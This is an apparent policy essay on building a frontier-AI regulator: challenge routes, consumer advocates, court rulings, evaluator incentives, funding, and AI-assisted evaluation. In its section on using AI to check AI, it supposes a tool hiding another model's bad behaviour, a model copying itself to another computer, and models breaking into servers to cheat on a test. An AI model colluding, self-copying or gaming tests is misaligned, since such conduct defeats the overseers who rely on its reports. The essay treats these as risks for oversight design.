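The regulator would not start with much public trust. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own country and 47% did not. Republicans were more trusting than Democrats, by 54% to 36%, which suggests that many people were judging the president at the time. In a Gallup survey the same spring, roughly seven in ten Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

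According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. This is a drawback of giving the regulator a single aim. Other agencies would have to deal with those subjects, and the regulator could at least pass complaints on to them.

In their 1991 article *Tripartism*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite propose including a public-interest group in the regulator's dealings with companies. They write that regular contact helps inspectors and companies cooperate, but also makes capture and corruption easier. Moving inspectors between companies or limiting their discretion reduces both corruption and cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite would instead give the group access to everything the regulator sees, a seat in its negotiations with the company and the same right as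 the regulator to take the company to court.

The critique *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how many ways interest groups have of influencing such arrangements. A developer might offer research grants to the group watching the regulator, or one of the group's main donors might own shares in a developer. Ayres and Braithwaite would make groups compete for the role, so that one that became too lenient could lose it to a rival. This is a useful safeguard, but someone other than the regulator should choose the winner, because the group is supposed to watch the regulator.

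### Seven routes of challenge

The times below are rough, and vary by country and agency.

| Route | Who can use it | Usual time | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reasons | Anyone | Immediate, if the law sets a date | Nothing directly, but other challenges depend on them |
| Public comment | Anyone | A month or two to comment, often over a year to a final rule | The wording of a general rule |
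| Appeal on the merits | Usually the company that lost | Weeks or months | The decision itself |
| Court review | Someone the decision harms | Days in an emergency, otherwise often a year or more | An unlawful decision, which usually goes back to the agency |
| Legislative hearing | Members of the committee | Weeks to arrange | The agency's budget, powers and reputation |
| Inspector general | Anyone may complain, but the inspector chooses the cases | Months or years | Nothing directly, though a report may force a change |
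| Sunset or renewal vote | The legislature | Every five to twelve years | Whether the agency survives, and with what powers |

The first requirement should be that the regulator publishes its reasons for approving or refusing a model, because nobody can argue with a decision that it has not explained. It will need to redact some details, and whoever chooses the redactions can use them to hide a weak argument. In its comments on OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that developers would make their own redactions, for reasons "broad enough to absorb almost anything". The institute proposed giving the regulator an unredacted copy and having someone rule on disputed redactions. The regulator's own reports need the same check, by someone who does not work for the regulator.

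### Who takes part in public comment

US agencies must normally publish a draft rule, invite comments and consider the substantive ones before they make the rule binding. This process applies to general rules, such as which tests a model must pass, but not to a decision about one model, and an agency can skip it in an emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that consultation helps to stop an agency from quietly rewriting its standards to suit the companies, but OpenAI's blueprint does not mention the process.

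Anyone can comment on a proposed rule, but companies seem to get most of the benefit. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) compared the final versions of more than 30 American rules from 1994 to 2001 with almost 1,700 comments on them. Of the commenters, only businesses influenced the rules' content, and they had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

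*Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, explains some of this. It covers all 264,709 comments on the rules that seven agencies proposed under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. Wealthier organisations commented more often, and agencies were more likely to use their wording in the explanation that accompanies a final rule. Organisations with more members had no such advantage. Much of the benefit of wealth seemed to come from more technical and better-argued comments, and little from campaign donations.

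An agency can repeat a commenter's words in its explanation without changing the rule, and it has good reason to pay attention to a well-argued comment. But the pattern is discouraging for anyone who hopes to influence an AI regulator through the number of comments. Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* reports that 100 organisations mobilised more than 80% of public comments, and that most of those organisations campaigned for public-interest causes. A hundred thousand form letters about AI risk may have less effect than ten pages from a developer's engineers showing that a proposed test doesn't measure what it should.

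The White House may also review a draft rule before the agency can issue it, and outsiders can ask for meetings during the review. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65% of participants in these meetings came from regulated industries and 12% from public-interest groups. In February 2025 President Trump extended this review to most independent agencies.

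Carpenter and colleagues suggest helping poorer organisations pay for legal and technical expertise. An AI regulator could give grants to hospitals, schools and unions to hire engineers who can help them respond to a consultation. A permanent office that only argues the public's side would have more time to build up knowledge.

### What official consumer advocates achieved

Since the early 1970s, 33 US states have created such offices for electricity customers. A state commission decides how much profit an electricity company may earn, and the company knows far more about its costs than the commission does. The consumer advocate can see everything the company files, call its own witnesses and appeal to the courts. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million.

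*The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) examined all 1,349 major reviews of electricity rates between 1980 and 2007. In states with a consumer advocate, commissions allowed companies a return on shareholders' money that was 0.45 percentage points lower on average. This reduced an average company's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%. Households also paid less relative to businesses, and companies asked for fewer reviews, perhaps because they expected a tougher hearing.

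An advocate can affect a regulator's decision by submitting expert evidence. In Illinois in 2006, Commonwealth Edison wanted to raise its rates by $337 million a year and earn a return of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board, a non-profit consumer advocate, hired an expert who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The state commission allowed 10.045%, less than the 10.19% its own staff had recommended. The commission had to take the expert's evidence seriously because a court could overturn a decision that had no reasonable basis in the evidence.

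States that wanted lower rates may have been more likely to create advocates. The researchers tried to separate this from the advocates' own effect by following states over time and using a statistical method designed for this problem. However, 16 of the 33 states had created their offices before the data began, and 12 of the others did so by 1983, so the data include few years from before the offices existed. The direction of the effect is therefore more convincing than its size. Lower profits are also not always better for the public, because a company that earns too little may neglect its power lines.

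An electricity commission can choose any figure between the two sides' proposals, and an AI regulator could also choose something between approving and refusing a release. It could limit the release to vetted customers, have one feature switched off or require extra monitoring, so an advocate would have plenty to bargain over. The advocate would need more money than an advocate in electricity cases has, because it would have to hire people who can test models.

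The law would also have to specify whom the advocate represents, because members of the public can have conflicting interests. A patient may be waiting for a new medical model, while a hospital may fear cyberattacks. The developer will already argue for an early release, so the advocate should represent those who would bear the risk.

The president could probably dismiss a federal advocate who was a government official. The advocate could instead be a non-profit organisation, like the Illinois board. It would have legal rights to information and be funded by a fee on developers. Its members could elect its directors, though the law would have to stop developers' employees from joining in large numbers.

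### Appeals and court review

An appeal on the merits is the most powerful challenge for whoever can bring one, because the tribunal decides whether the regulator made the right decision and can replace it with a better one. British telecoms companies could once appeal this way against most decisions by Ofcom, the communications regulator. The government complained that big companies used these appeals to delay decisions, and in 2017 Parliament limited the tribunal to deciding whether Ofcom had acted lawfully. An AI tribunal could avoid much of the delay if it had a few technical members, a deadline of days and the power to order one more test instead of hearing months of expert argument.

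A court normally asks only whether the regulator obeyed the law, followed a fair procedure and had a rational basis for its decision. The EU's AI Act lets the Court of Justice go further when the Commission fines a developer, by cancelling, reducing or increasing the fine.

Two Supreme Court decisions in June 2024 changed how US courts review agency decisions. In *Loper Bright*, fishing companies objected to paying for government-required observers on their boats. Judges previously had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Under the 6–3 ruling, they must use their own judgment and may not defer to the agency just because the law is ambiguous (ELR, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, 2024). The agency's view can still inform the judge, according to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP, 2024).

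Suppose a regulator uses a law covering "imminent" risks to stop a model that can help design a weapon. Before 2024, the regulator would probably have won in court if its reading of "imminent" was reasonable. A judge now decides what the word means, but should still respect the testers' finding about what the model can do. Congress can reduce the uncertainty by expressly giving the regulator discretion to fill in the details.

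The other decision, *SEC v. Jarkesy*, concerned a fine that an in-house SEC judge had imposed on a fund manager for fraud. The Supreme Court ruled that the manager had a right to a jury, so the SEC must now seek such fines in court. The ruling raised doubts about whether many other agencies can impose their own penalties.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court settled some of those doubts in a case about fines on AT&T and Verizon. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Federal Communications Commission may find that a company broke the law and set a penalty, because the company does not have to pay until the government wins its case in a new jury trial. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the two companies had paid because they believed in good faith that the orders required them to, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue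 Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026).

An AI regulator could therefore publish a finding and a proposed fine, and let the developer choose between paying and going to trial. Some developers would pay to avoid the publicity. But one with billions in cash could wait years for the trial, and the jury might have to hear secret evidence about weapons. *Jarkesy* probably doesn't affect orders to withdraw a model, because it concerns money penalties. Given these rulings, it makes sense to rely less on fines, and it matters more that the regulator has a workable power to order withdrawals.

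### Slower routes through the legislature

Legislative hearings take a lot of work, and committee members get little credit for most of them. Richard Hall and Kristina Miler argue that lobbyists do much of the work for legislators who already agree with them. Judge-Lord found in *Policy Influence* that lobbying coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them, and that members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions. A law could offset this a little by requiring a yearly hearing at which the public advocate also testifies.

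An inspector general is better at finding out what happened inside an agency. If someone alleges that a political aide told evaluators to drop an inconvenient test, the inspector can demand the emails. But the work is slow. The Transportation Department's inspector general published the main report on the certification of the 737 MAX in February 2021, almost two years after the second crash.

A sunset clause ends an agency's powers on a set date unless the legislature renews them. Texas reviews most of its state agencies this way, usually every 12 years. The method suits AI because a law from 2027 may be outdated by 2034, but it also makes it easy for opponents to abolish the regulator by blocking renewal.

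The US programme that protected high-risk chemical plants from terrorists expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409–1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and inspections stopped. A safer sunset clause for an AI regulator would require a public review and a vote every five years, but keep the regulator's powers in force if the vote didn't happen.

### Why it is hard to appeal an approval

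When a regulator approves a model, the people the model could harm may not know they are at risk, so usually only developers appeal. Officials therefore have a reason to approve doubtful cases, because approvals are less likely to be appealed than refusals.

American law on who may sue makes this worse. In June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a case brought by doctors who wanted to reverse the FDA's decisions to make an abortion drug easier to get. The doctors did not prescribe the drug and could not show that the FDA's decisions had injured them. The Court suggested that they take their concerns to the agency, the president or Congress. A hospital that feared an attack by criminals using an approved model might likewise be unable to challenge the approval in court until the attack happened.

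Most of the American proposals would let a model go on sale unless the government acts. This would create a further problem, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that judges should usually not review an agency's decision to do nothing. If officials examine a model and take no action, there may be no decision for anyone to challenge.

The simplest remedy is to require the regulator to publish a signed decision, with reasons, on every model it reviews. People who asked for those reasons and were refused would then have a better chance in court, because judges have accepted the denial of legally required information as an injury.

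Congress could also set up an appeals panel inside the regulator and let the public advocate bring cases to it. The limits on who may sue in federal court do not apply to agencies, so the advocate would not have to find someone who had already been hurt. Under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, a senior official whom the president can dismiss would probably need the power to overrule the panel. The law could at least require that official to issue any reversal in writing and within a few days.

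The EU already has something similar for the environment. Environmental groups that meet certain conditions can ask the Commission to reconsider decisions, including approvals of pesticides and genetically modified crops. They have eight weeks to ask, and the Commission must answer within 22 weeks. If the answer is no, they can go to court. Extending this right to decisions about frontier AI would be fairly easy, but the deadlines would have to be much shorter.

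Rights to challenge approvals can also do harm. A developer might secretly pay a group to delay a competitor's model, or a group opposed to all AI might appeal every approval. Allowing only the official advocate to suspend a release, once per model and for a fixed number of days, would limit the damage. Everyone else could still ask for a review while the model was on sale.

### One release decision, day by day

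Suppose a developer must get approval before releasing a model, and the regulator has 30 days to decide. That is too little time for a useful public consultation on how to test the model, so the important consultation took place a year earlier, when the regulator proposed a test of whether a model can break into hospital networks. Hospitals commented that the simulated networks looked nothing like their own, and the regulator changed the simulations.

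On day 1, the regulator announces that a review has begun and gives the public advocate the developer's full file. By day 10, the evaluators have found that the model can break into three of ten simulated networks. The developer adds a safeguard, and on day 14 the model fails to break into any of the ten. The advocate's engineers notice that the developer designed the safeguard using results from those same networks. They ask for a new test on five networks the developer has never seen. On day 22, the model breaks into two of them.

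The regulator sends both sides a draft decision on day 25. The draft would allow release to vetted security companies but block public release until the developer fixes the safeguard. Both sides reply by day 28, and the regulator publishes its decision and reasons on day 30.

The developer or the advocate then has five days to appeal, and the panel has ten days to rule. If the advocate appealed the decisions on four of the 20 models reviewed in a year, and each appeal delayed release by the full 15 days, the average delay across all 20 would be three days. An appeal should not suspend an emergency order to withdraw a model already on sale.

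A court could later review the panel's ruling, with a clear record of the tests and arguments. Hearings, the inspector general and the renewal vote come too late to change this decision. They are better suited to finding patterns, such as a regulator turning down every new test the advocate requested.

### Findings too dangerous to publish

The report on the hospital test can't explain how the model got in. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that a body testing frontier models would soon produce findings that are themselves national security assets. Sunstein suggests that an AI commission might write classified and public versions of its first report on risks. Two versions would also work for individual decisions, but only if someone independent read both and could object if the public one was misleading.

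Britain has used cleared lawyers for a related purpose since 1997. When the government relies on secret evidence to deport someone as a security risk, a "special advocate" sees the evidence and challenges it on that person's behalf. After seeing it, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person without permission, so the advocate may never hear an innocent explanation the person could give. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the case against them to give their lawyers effective instructions.

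This restriction would hinder an AI regulator's public advocate less, because the advocate would represent the public instead of one accused person. But the advocate still could not tell hospitals which weakness the model had exploited, and only the hospitals know which old machines they have connected to their networks. The advocate could collect that information from them before each review began. The public version should also have to state what kind of harm the testers found, how serious it was and what the regulator did about it.

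Judges in the US surveillance court can also call on outsiders with security clearance. A 2015 law requires the court to keep a list of at least five and to appoint one in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. An AI law should involve the advocate in every review, since officials are unlikely to invite criticism of a decision they already want to make.

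The executive branch could undermine the advocate's role because it grants security clearances and can revoke them. In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend the clearances of lawyers at firms he regarded as opponents. Judges struck down several of those orders that year, but courts have traditionally been reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions. Congress could bar any approval from taking effect until a cleared advocate confirms in writing that he or she has seen the whole file. A president who wanted a model released quickly would then have a reason not to revoke the advocate's clearance.

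## Recruiting experts and paying for them

Every challenge to a regulator's decision depends on evaluators who can test a frontier model and explain what they found. Few people can do this work, and most of them could earn far more at a developer. The regulator also has to give its experts a reason to keep learning, because knowledge of frontier models soon goes out of date.

### Why officials bother to become expert

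Learning a technical subject takes effort, and a civil servant's pay is usually the same with or without it. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) explains why some officials learn anyway. In its mathematical model, "zealots" care about policy, while "slackers" care only about pay and effort. The legislature can't reward expertise with money, but it can reward an official with discretion, meaning room to depart from the standard policy. Discretion attracts zealots because they care about the result, but it leaves slackers indifferent.

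In a simplified version, an official must decide how strict the conditions on a model's release should be. The standard conditions are 0, and the right answer is equally likely to be +1 (stricter) or −1 (looser). Finding out which is right takes the official 1.6 units of time and effort. The official's loss from a wrong decision is w times the square of the error, where w measures how much the official cares about getting it right.

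An official who doesn't know the answer does best by choosing 0, which gives an error of 1 in either case and so a loss of w. With full discretion, an official who has learned the answer chooses it and loses nothing, so learning is worth w. If w is 2, learning is worth more than its cost of 1.6, and the official learns.

Suppose that the legislature fears abuse and allows only policies between −0.5 and +0.5. An informed official can go no further than the nearer limit, which leaves an error of 0.5 and a loss of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Learning then reduces the loss by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5. That gain is too small to justify the effort, so the official stops learning and applies the standard conditions to every model. Limits of −0.6 and +0.6 would raise the gain to 1.68 and make learning worthwhile again. But an official with a w of 1 gains at most 1, and so would not study for a single decision however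 much discretion the legislature allowed.

Job security can help, because knowledge is worth more to someone who expects to use it again. Suppose the official with a w of 1 has full discretion and may face a second decision of the same kind, and that any replacement would know nothing. Learning is then worth 1 for the first decision and another 1 for the second if the official still has the job. It covers the cost of 1.6 only if the chance of still having the job is at least 60%. Job security has the same effect in Gailmard and Patty's full model, so making evaluators easy for a president to dismiss would also weaken their incentive to become good at the work.

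People who care a great deal may also be biased. One evaluator may have joined the agency because they fear a catastrophe, and another because they hope AI will cure diseases. Suppose an expert always wants conditions 0.5 stricter than the legislature would choose with the same knowledge. If the legislature's loss is the squared error, giving the expert full discretion leads to a loss of 0.25, compared with 1 if an ignorant official always chose 0. The legislature should prefer the ignorant official only if the expert's bias exceeds 1.

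Gailmard and Patty conclude that a legislature can have politicised experts or none, but not neutral ones. This conclusion depends on their assumption that officials care about either policy or material rewards. Many scientists also want their peers' respect, which gives them a reason to learn without favouring strict or loose rules. An agency can use this motive by giving evaluators wide discretion over how to test a model and what to report, but not over how much risk is acceptable.

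### When the boss knows less than the staff

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. An agency head who knows little about a model will usually approve whatever the evaluators recommend, because overruling them blindly could lead to a worse decision. The evaluators then have real authority, although the head has formal authority.

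A head who investigates personally can overrule a bad recommendation, but the evaluators will put in less effort if they expect to be overruled often. In the model, if the head finds the best option independently half the time, the evaluators' reward for investigating halves. They may also withhold useful information from a head whose aims differ from theirs, since it would help the head overrule them. Letting the evaluators make the final decision encourages effort, but the head then has to accept some choices that suit the evaluators better than the agency.

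The same reasoning applies to a regulator and a developer. An agency that can't reproduce a developer's tests may have formal authority over a release while the developer has real authority. Congress could expand the agency's legal powers without changing this.

CAISI's experience in June 2026 shows how little influence experts can have. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's restricted models days before the company had to disable them. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the decision came out of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the centre's evaluations seem to have mattered little. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, left that summer, as did its director. Nobody has shown that this was why they left, but experts who can work elsewhere have little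 reason to stay where their findings don't affect decisions.

Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise in which subordinates act without prior approval, and the superior can reverse their decisions afterwards but loses something by doing so. Publishing the evaluators' signed reports automatically would have a similar effect, because the head would be unlikely to overrule the evaluators in public over small disagreements.

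### Competing with developers for staff

Thomas uses $1 million a year as a rough benchmark for hiring a very good AI engineer. The maximum salary on the ordinary US civil service scale was $195,200 in 2025. The think tank IFP uses that salary in its estimates for CAISI and puts the cost of each employee at about $350,000, including overheads. It recommends using special federal hiring authorities to pay team leaders and senior researchers more. The authority for senior scientists allowed only about $225,000 in 2025, so it would do little to close the gap with Thomas's benchmark.

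Congress has let the main banking agencies set their own pay scales since 1989, and it gave the SEC similar freedom in 2002. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, but the Act gives its new office no such authority. Paying 50 evaluators $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, which is a small sum for a national government. The harder problem is political, because each evaluator would earn two and a half times the president's salary.

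Britain has hired good people for much less than AI developers pay. In 2025 its AI Security Institute advertised research jobs paying up to about £145,000. At the top level, more than half of that was a technical allowance added to an ordinary civil service salary. A public agency can also let its staff examine unreleased models from several competing companies, which no developer can offer.

Higher pay alone won't build expertise. In Gailmard and Patty's model, a government that paid more than private employers would keep the slackers as well as the zealots, and the slackers still wouldn't learn anything. Promotion therefore has to depend on skill. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) find that well-designed wages and promotion standards can encourage motivated officials to gain expertise and stay, but that the right rules are quite different when private employers value that expertise.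 AI developers will pay for many of the skills an evaluator needs, so evaluators have good reasons to learn even in a badly run agency. The regulator's main difficulty will be keeping them afterwards.

Hiding a dangerous ability in a model to see who finds it, as suggested for private regulators, could also show an agency which of its own evaluators are most skilled. The agency could promote those who do well to senior technical posts without making them managers, since managing may leave them less time for testing.

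Some officials would rely on temporary staff instead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that the government needs to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI already offers guest researcher arrangements alongside federal jobs, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Thomas would have developers lend employees to the technical committees that draft an industry body's rules, while permanent staff report to its board.

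SCSP's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) compares four ways to staff an AI authority. Permanent employees preserve the agency's knowledge but may lose touch with developments in industry. Visiting fellows bring recent knowledge but take much of what they learn with them when they leave. Outside contractors cost less but may not have enough time for a difficult review. A government-funded research centre could maintain a lasting team, though it would still have to attract good people.

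If a newcomer needs six months to learn the agency's tests and each developer's habits, learning takes up a quarter of a two-year visit but only a tenth of a five-year stay. The agency should therefore have permanent staff lead each evaluation and use visitors for new methods. Visitors raise the same concerns as the revolving door, so they should not work on their own employer's models.

Good evaluators also want computers powerful enough for serious experiments. IFP sets aside only 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, or about $6 million in its larger budget for CAISI. That may be too little if testers have to run a model for days at a time to see what it can do. The British institute advertises priority access to national computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion.

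### Careers built on published work

Scientists build reputations by publishing, so a ban on publication makes a job less attractive even if the pay stays the same. An evaluator who left after a year of secret work would have little to show the next employer. In June, the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Senator Budd's office raised reports of such an order in a letter to two senior White House officials that month (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Transformer also found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

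Publication can also distort the work, because frightening results attract more attention than reassuring ones. The agency could reduce this by publishing every completed evaluation and giving staff as much credit for evaluations that find no danger as for those that do. If the details are too dangerous to publish, reviewers with security clearance could assess the work when staff are considered for promotion.

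Political interference also discourages applicants. Collin Burns, the director CAISI lost within days in April, was a former Anthropic researcher. According to Transformer, the White House removed him partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. An expert considering a job at the centre would reasonably wonder whether its leadership would soon change and whether they could be removed for having worked at a company the White House dislikes.

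### Staff and budgets in 2026

CAISI's appropriation has been $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. It also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its resources for 2026 to about $15 million. The loan explains why ABC News reports that the British institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, while Transformer reports that it has almost six times as much money.

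| Body | Yearly funding | Staff | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Less than a third of the British institute's | No |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | No |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 140, of whom about 40 work on AI safety | Yes, through the Commission |

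At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per employee, CAISI's appropriation would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computers. The EU's safety unit is larger, but it would have only about eight people per company even if it did nothing but monitor the five biggest American developers. It also has to deal with European and Chinese developers, write guidance and prepare cases that will hold up in court.

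The White House has requested $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027. IFP calculates that $26 million would pay for basic evaluations and that the centre would need $84 million to do everything in the administration's own AI plan. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does, it would spend $850 million. The House bill to put CAISI into law would provide $20 million a year. Obernolte, its sponsor, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount, FedScoop reported.

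An agency's budget is only a rough guide to what it can do. A better measure would be the share of developers' most important safety claims that its staff have reproduced. If a developer reports that its model refuses to help with a dangerous virus and the agency has only read the report, that claim should not count toward that share.

### What happened when bank supervisors quit

An office move in American bank supervision shows what can happen when the supervisors leave but the rules stay the same. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies savings and loan associations, lenders that mainly made home loans. A regional office in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised the associations in five states. In September 1983 the office moved to Dallas at short notice, mainly because Dallas had better transport links.

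Most of the supervisors refused to move. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, an earlier draft by Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), reports that 37 of the supervision division's 48 employees resigned. That left two field supervisors for almost 500 lenders, and normal supervision did not return for about two years. Since the lenders' finances had not caused the move, the researchers could compare these lenders with similar ones elsewhere that followed the same federal rules.

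The lenders in the affected region took more risk. By the end of 1985, their risky property investments had risen, as a share of assets, by about 7 percentage points more than those of lenders in other regions. The average lender's own capital was only about 3.5% of its assets, so losing half of that extra investment could have wiped out its capital. The affected lenders also grew 15% to 21% faster, and used accounting tricks to make their capital look stronger than it was.

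In early 1986 other regions lent 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week inspection campaign. The extra risk-taking stopped growing, even though the visiting staff knew little about the local lenders, but much of the damage was already done. The 2018 draft estimates that the gap in supervision raised the odds of failure by about 30% and caused roughly 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. Failures also cost more because supervisors were slower to close lenders that had run out of capital.

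Falling oil prices, which hurt parts of the region in the same years, are unlikely to explain the results. Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, and oil mattered equally little in both states. Commercial banks in the affected region, which had a different supervisor, did not take on the same extra risk. The evidence on risk-taking is therefore strong, but the number of failures is less certain because the researchers calculated it from the risks the lenders took.

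More supervision does not necessarily hold companies back. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser) found that large banks that received more attention from supervisors had safer loans but did not grow more slowly or earn less.

AI developers differ from these lenders, whose depositors had government insurance and so had little reason to worry about risky loans. A developer's customers may be more alert, at least to faults that affect them. But much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders, and competition gives developers a reason to take risks. The study is a warning against passing a detailed AI law without money for staff, which is what the FRONTIER Act would do. It also suggests that Congress should let the regulator quickly borrow trained evaluators from national laboratories or allied governments if many of its own staff resign.

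### Who should pay?

Legislatures usually fund regulators through annual appropriations. Elected representatives can then decide whether the agency deserves its budget, but they can also punish it for an unpopular decision. An agency funded this way depends on both Congress and the White House, as the FTC does. An evaluator deciding whether to leave a secure job may not trust funding that could disappear in a year.

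A regulator can charge fees to the companies it regulates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget this way. It charges more than $300 for each hour its staff spend on an application, and it also charges the owner of each operating reactor over $5 million a year. Congress still decides how much the commission may spend, so the fees save taxpayers money but don't free the commission from political control. When old plants close, the commission has to divide its shared costs among fewer reactors, which gives the remaining owners a strong reason to demand a smaller regulator.

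Drug companies' fees pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on medicines for people. The law that authorises the largest of these fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry, so the companies that pay for reviews can also influence their speed. If Congress renews the law late, the agency has to prepare to lay off reviewers. As a useful safeguard, the FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum level.

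Fees would make a frontier AI regulator especially dependent on each company that pays them, because there are so few developers. If five companies shared an $84 million budget equally, each would pay almost $17 million, and the agency would lose a fifth of its income if one closed or stopped building frontier models. SCSP warns that an authority that seems dependent on fees may have a reason to please the companies that pay them. FINRA spreads its fees across about 3,000 firms, so it depends less on any one of them.

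Thomas proposes a levy on providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. Everyone who used American data centres would contribute, including companies running foreign or open-weight models, and no single developer would have much leverage over the budget. The law would set a minimum and maximum rate. If providers sold $200 billion of computing a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise $100 million.

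The levy on computing sales would not be fully independent of developers, because Google sells computing and also builds frontier models, while Microsoft and Amazon have large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. The law would have to count computing that companies use in their own data centres, or the largest developers could avoid the levy by building more of them. The levy would also raise more money when AI companies expanded, so the agency might be reluctant to slow them down. Tying the agency's budget to wages and adjusting the levy's rate each year to raise only that amount would avoid this problem.

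| Method | Who pays | Whom the agency comes to depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Taxpayers | Congress and the White House |
| Fees on developers | A few regulated companies | Those companies, and politicians who authorise the fees |
| Levy on computing | Computing providers and their customers | The largest providers, and politicians who set the rate |

Congress can give an agency lasting funding without an annual vote. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld such an arrangement for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws money from the Federal Reserve. But such funding can still be withheld or cut. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head, a Trump appointee, declined to request the next payment, and that summer Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

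A computing levy with a fixed budget is the best of these methods for a frontier AI regulator. The money should reach the agency automatically, so that a head who wants to weaken the agency can't do so by refusing to request funds. Congress could still change the law, but it would have to do so openly. The levy should never depend on how many models the agency approves or how quickly.

### Using AI to check AI

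AI tools could let a small staff do much more. Testing a frontier model can produce hundreds of pages of its written reasoning, and IFP notes that evaluators have to read them to check whether the model solved a problem properly or the test was faulty. AI could sort those records, write new test questions and compare a developer's safety report with earlier ones. It could also run many experiments overnight, though the agency would need a larger computing budget.

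Suppose an evaluation produces 10,000 records and one person can read 40 a day. Reading them all would take 250 working days, or about a year. If an AI tool marked 200 as suspicious, the same person could read those and check a random sample of 400 from the rest in 15 working days.

If none of the 400 sampled records contained a problem, the agency could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.75% of the unmarked records did. As many as 73 bad records could still remain among the other 9,800, and one of them could be the only sign that the model had tried to copy itself to another computer. The agency would need to plant known problems among the records to see how often the tool missed them.

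*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) looks for lessons in how legislatures and courts control expert agencies whose work they can't fully understand. Legislatures give agencies limited tasks, and courts require them to explain their decisions and consider the evidence. A regulator could control its AI tools in a similar way. For example, AI might propose which dangers to test first, but a person would have to approve any large change in priorities. Caputo suggests that some decisions, such as where to set the most important risk thresholds, may be too significant to delegate without close human direction.

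An AI model's stated reasons are a weaker safeguard than an official's, because they may not reflect how the model reached its answer. To check an official's reasons, a court can question the official under oath and examine old emails. Caputo hopes that studying a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning will eventually give people even more insight into models than they have into officials. Until those methods are reliable, evaluators should repeat any important test whose result depends on an AI tool's judgment.

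The most capable tools are likely to come from the companies the agency regulates, which creates several risks. A developer that runs the tool on its own computers might see the agency's confidential tests and train its next model to pass them. It could also change the tool without warning or withdraw it during a dispute. A model may miss the same faults as a newer model from the same company, because both learned from similar data. In the worst case, it might deliberately hide another model's bad behaviour, which is hard to dismiss after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers to cheat on a test.

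An agency could reduce these risks by using one company's model to check another's and comparing the results with those of an open-weight model run on its own computers. It should keep its most sensitive tests off any system a developer can see. Agreement among the models would still be weak evidence if their developers had trained them in similar ways. For the most dangerous abilities, the agency needs staff who can design and interpret tests without help from any developer's model, and it should have them practise this every year.

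## Keeping officials and outside evaluators impartial

Even a skilled evaluator may have reasons to understate a frontier model's flaws. The evaluator may own shares in the developer, want its contract renewed, or hope to work there. Regular close contact with the developer's engineers can also affect an evaluator's judgement, even if nobody offers them anything.

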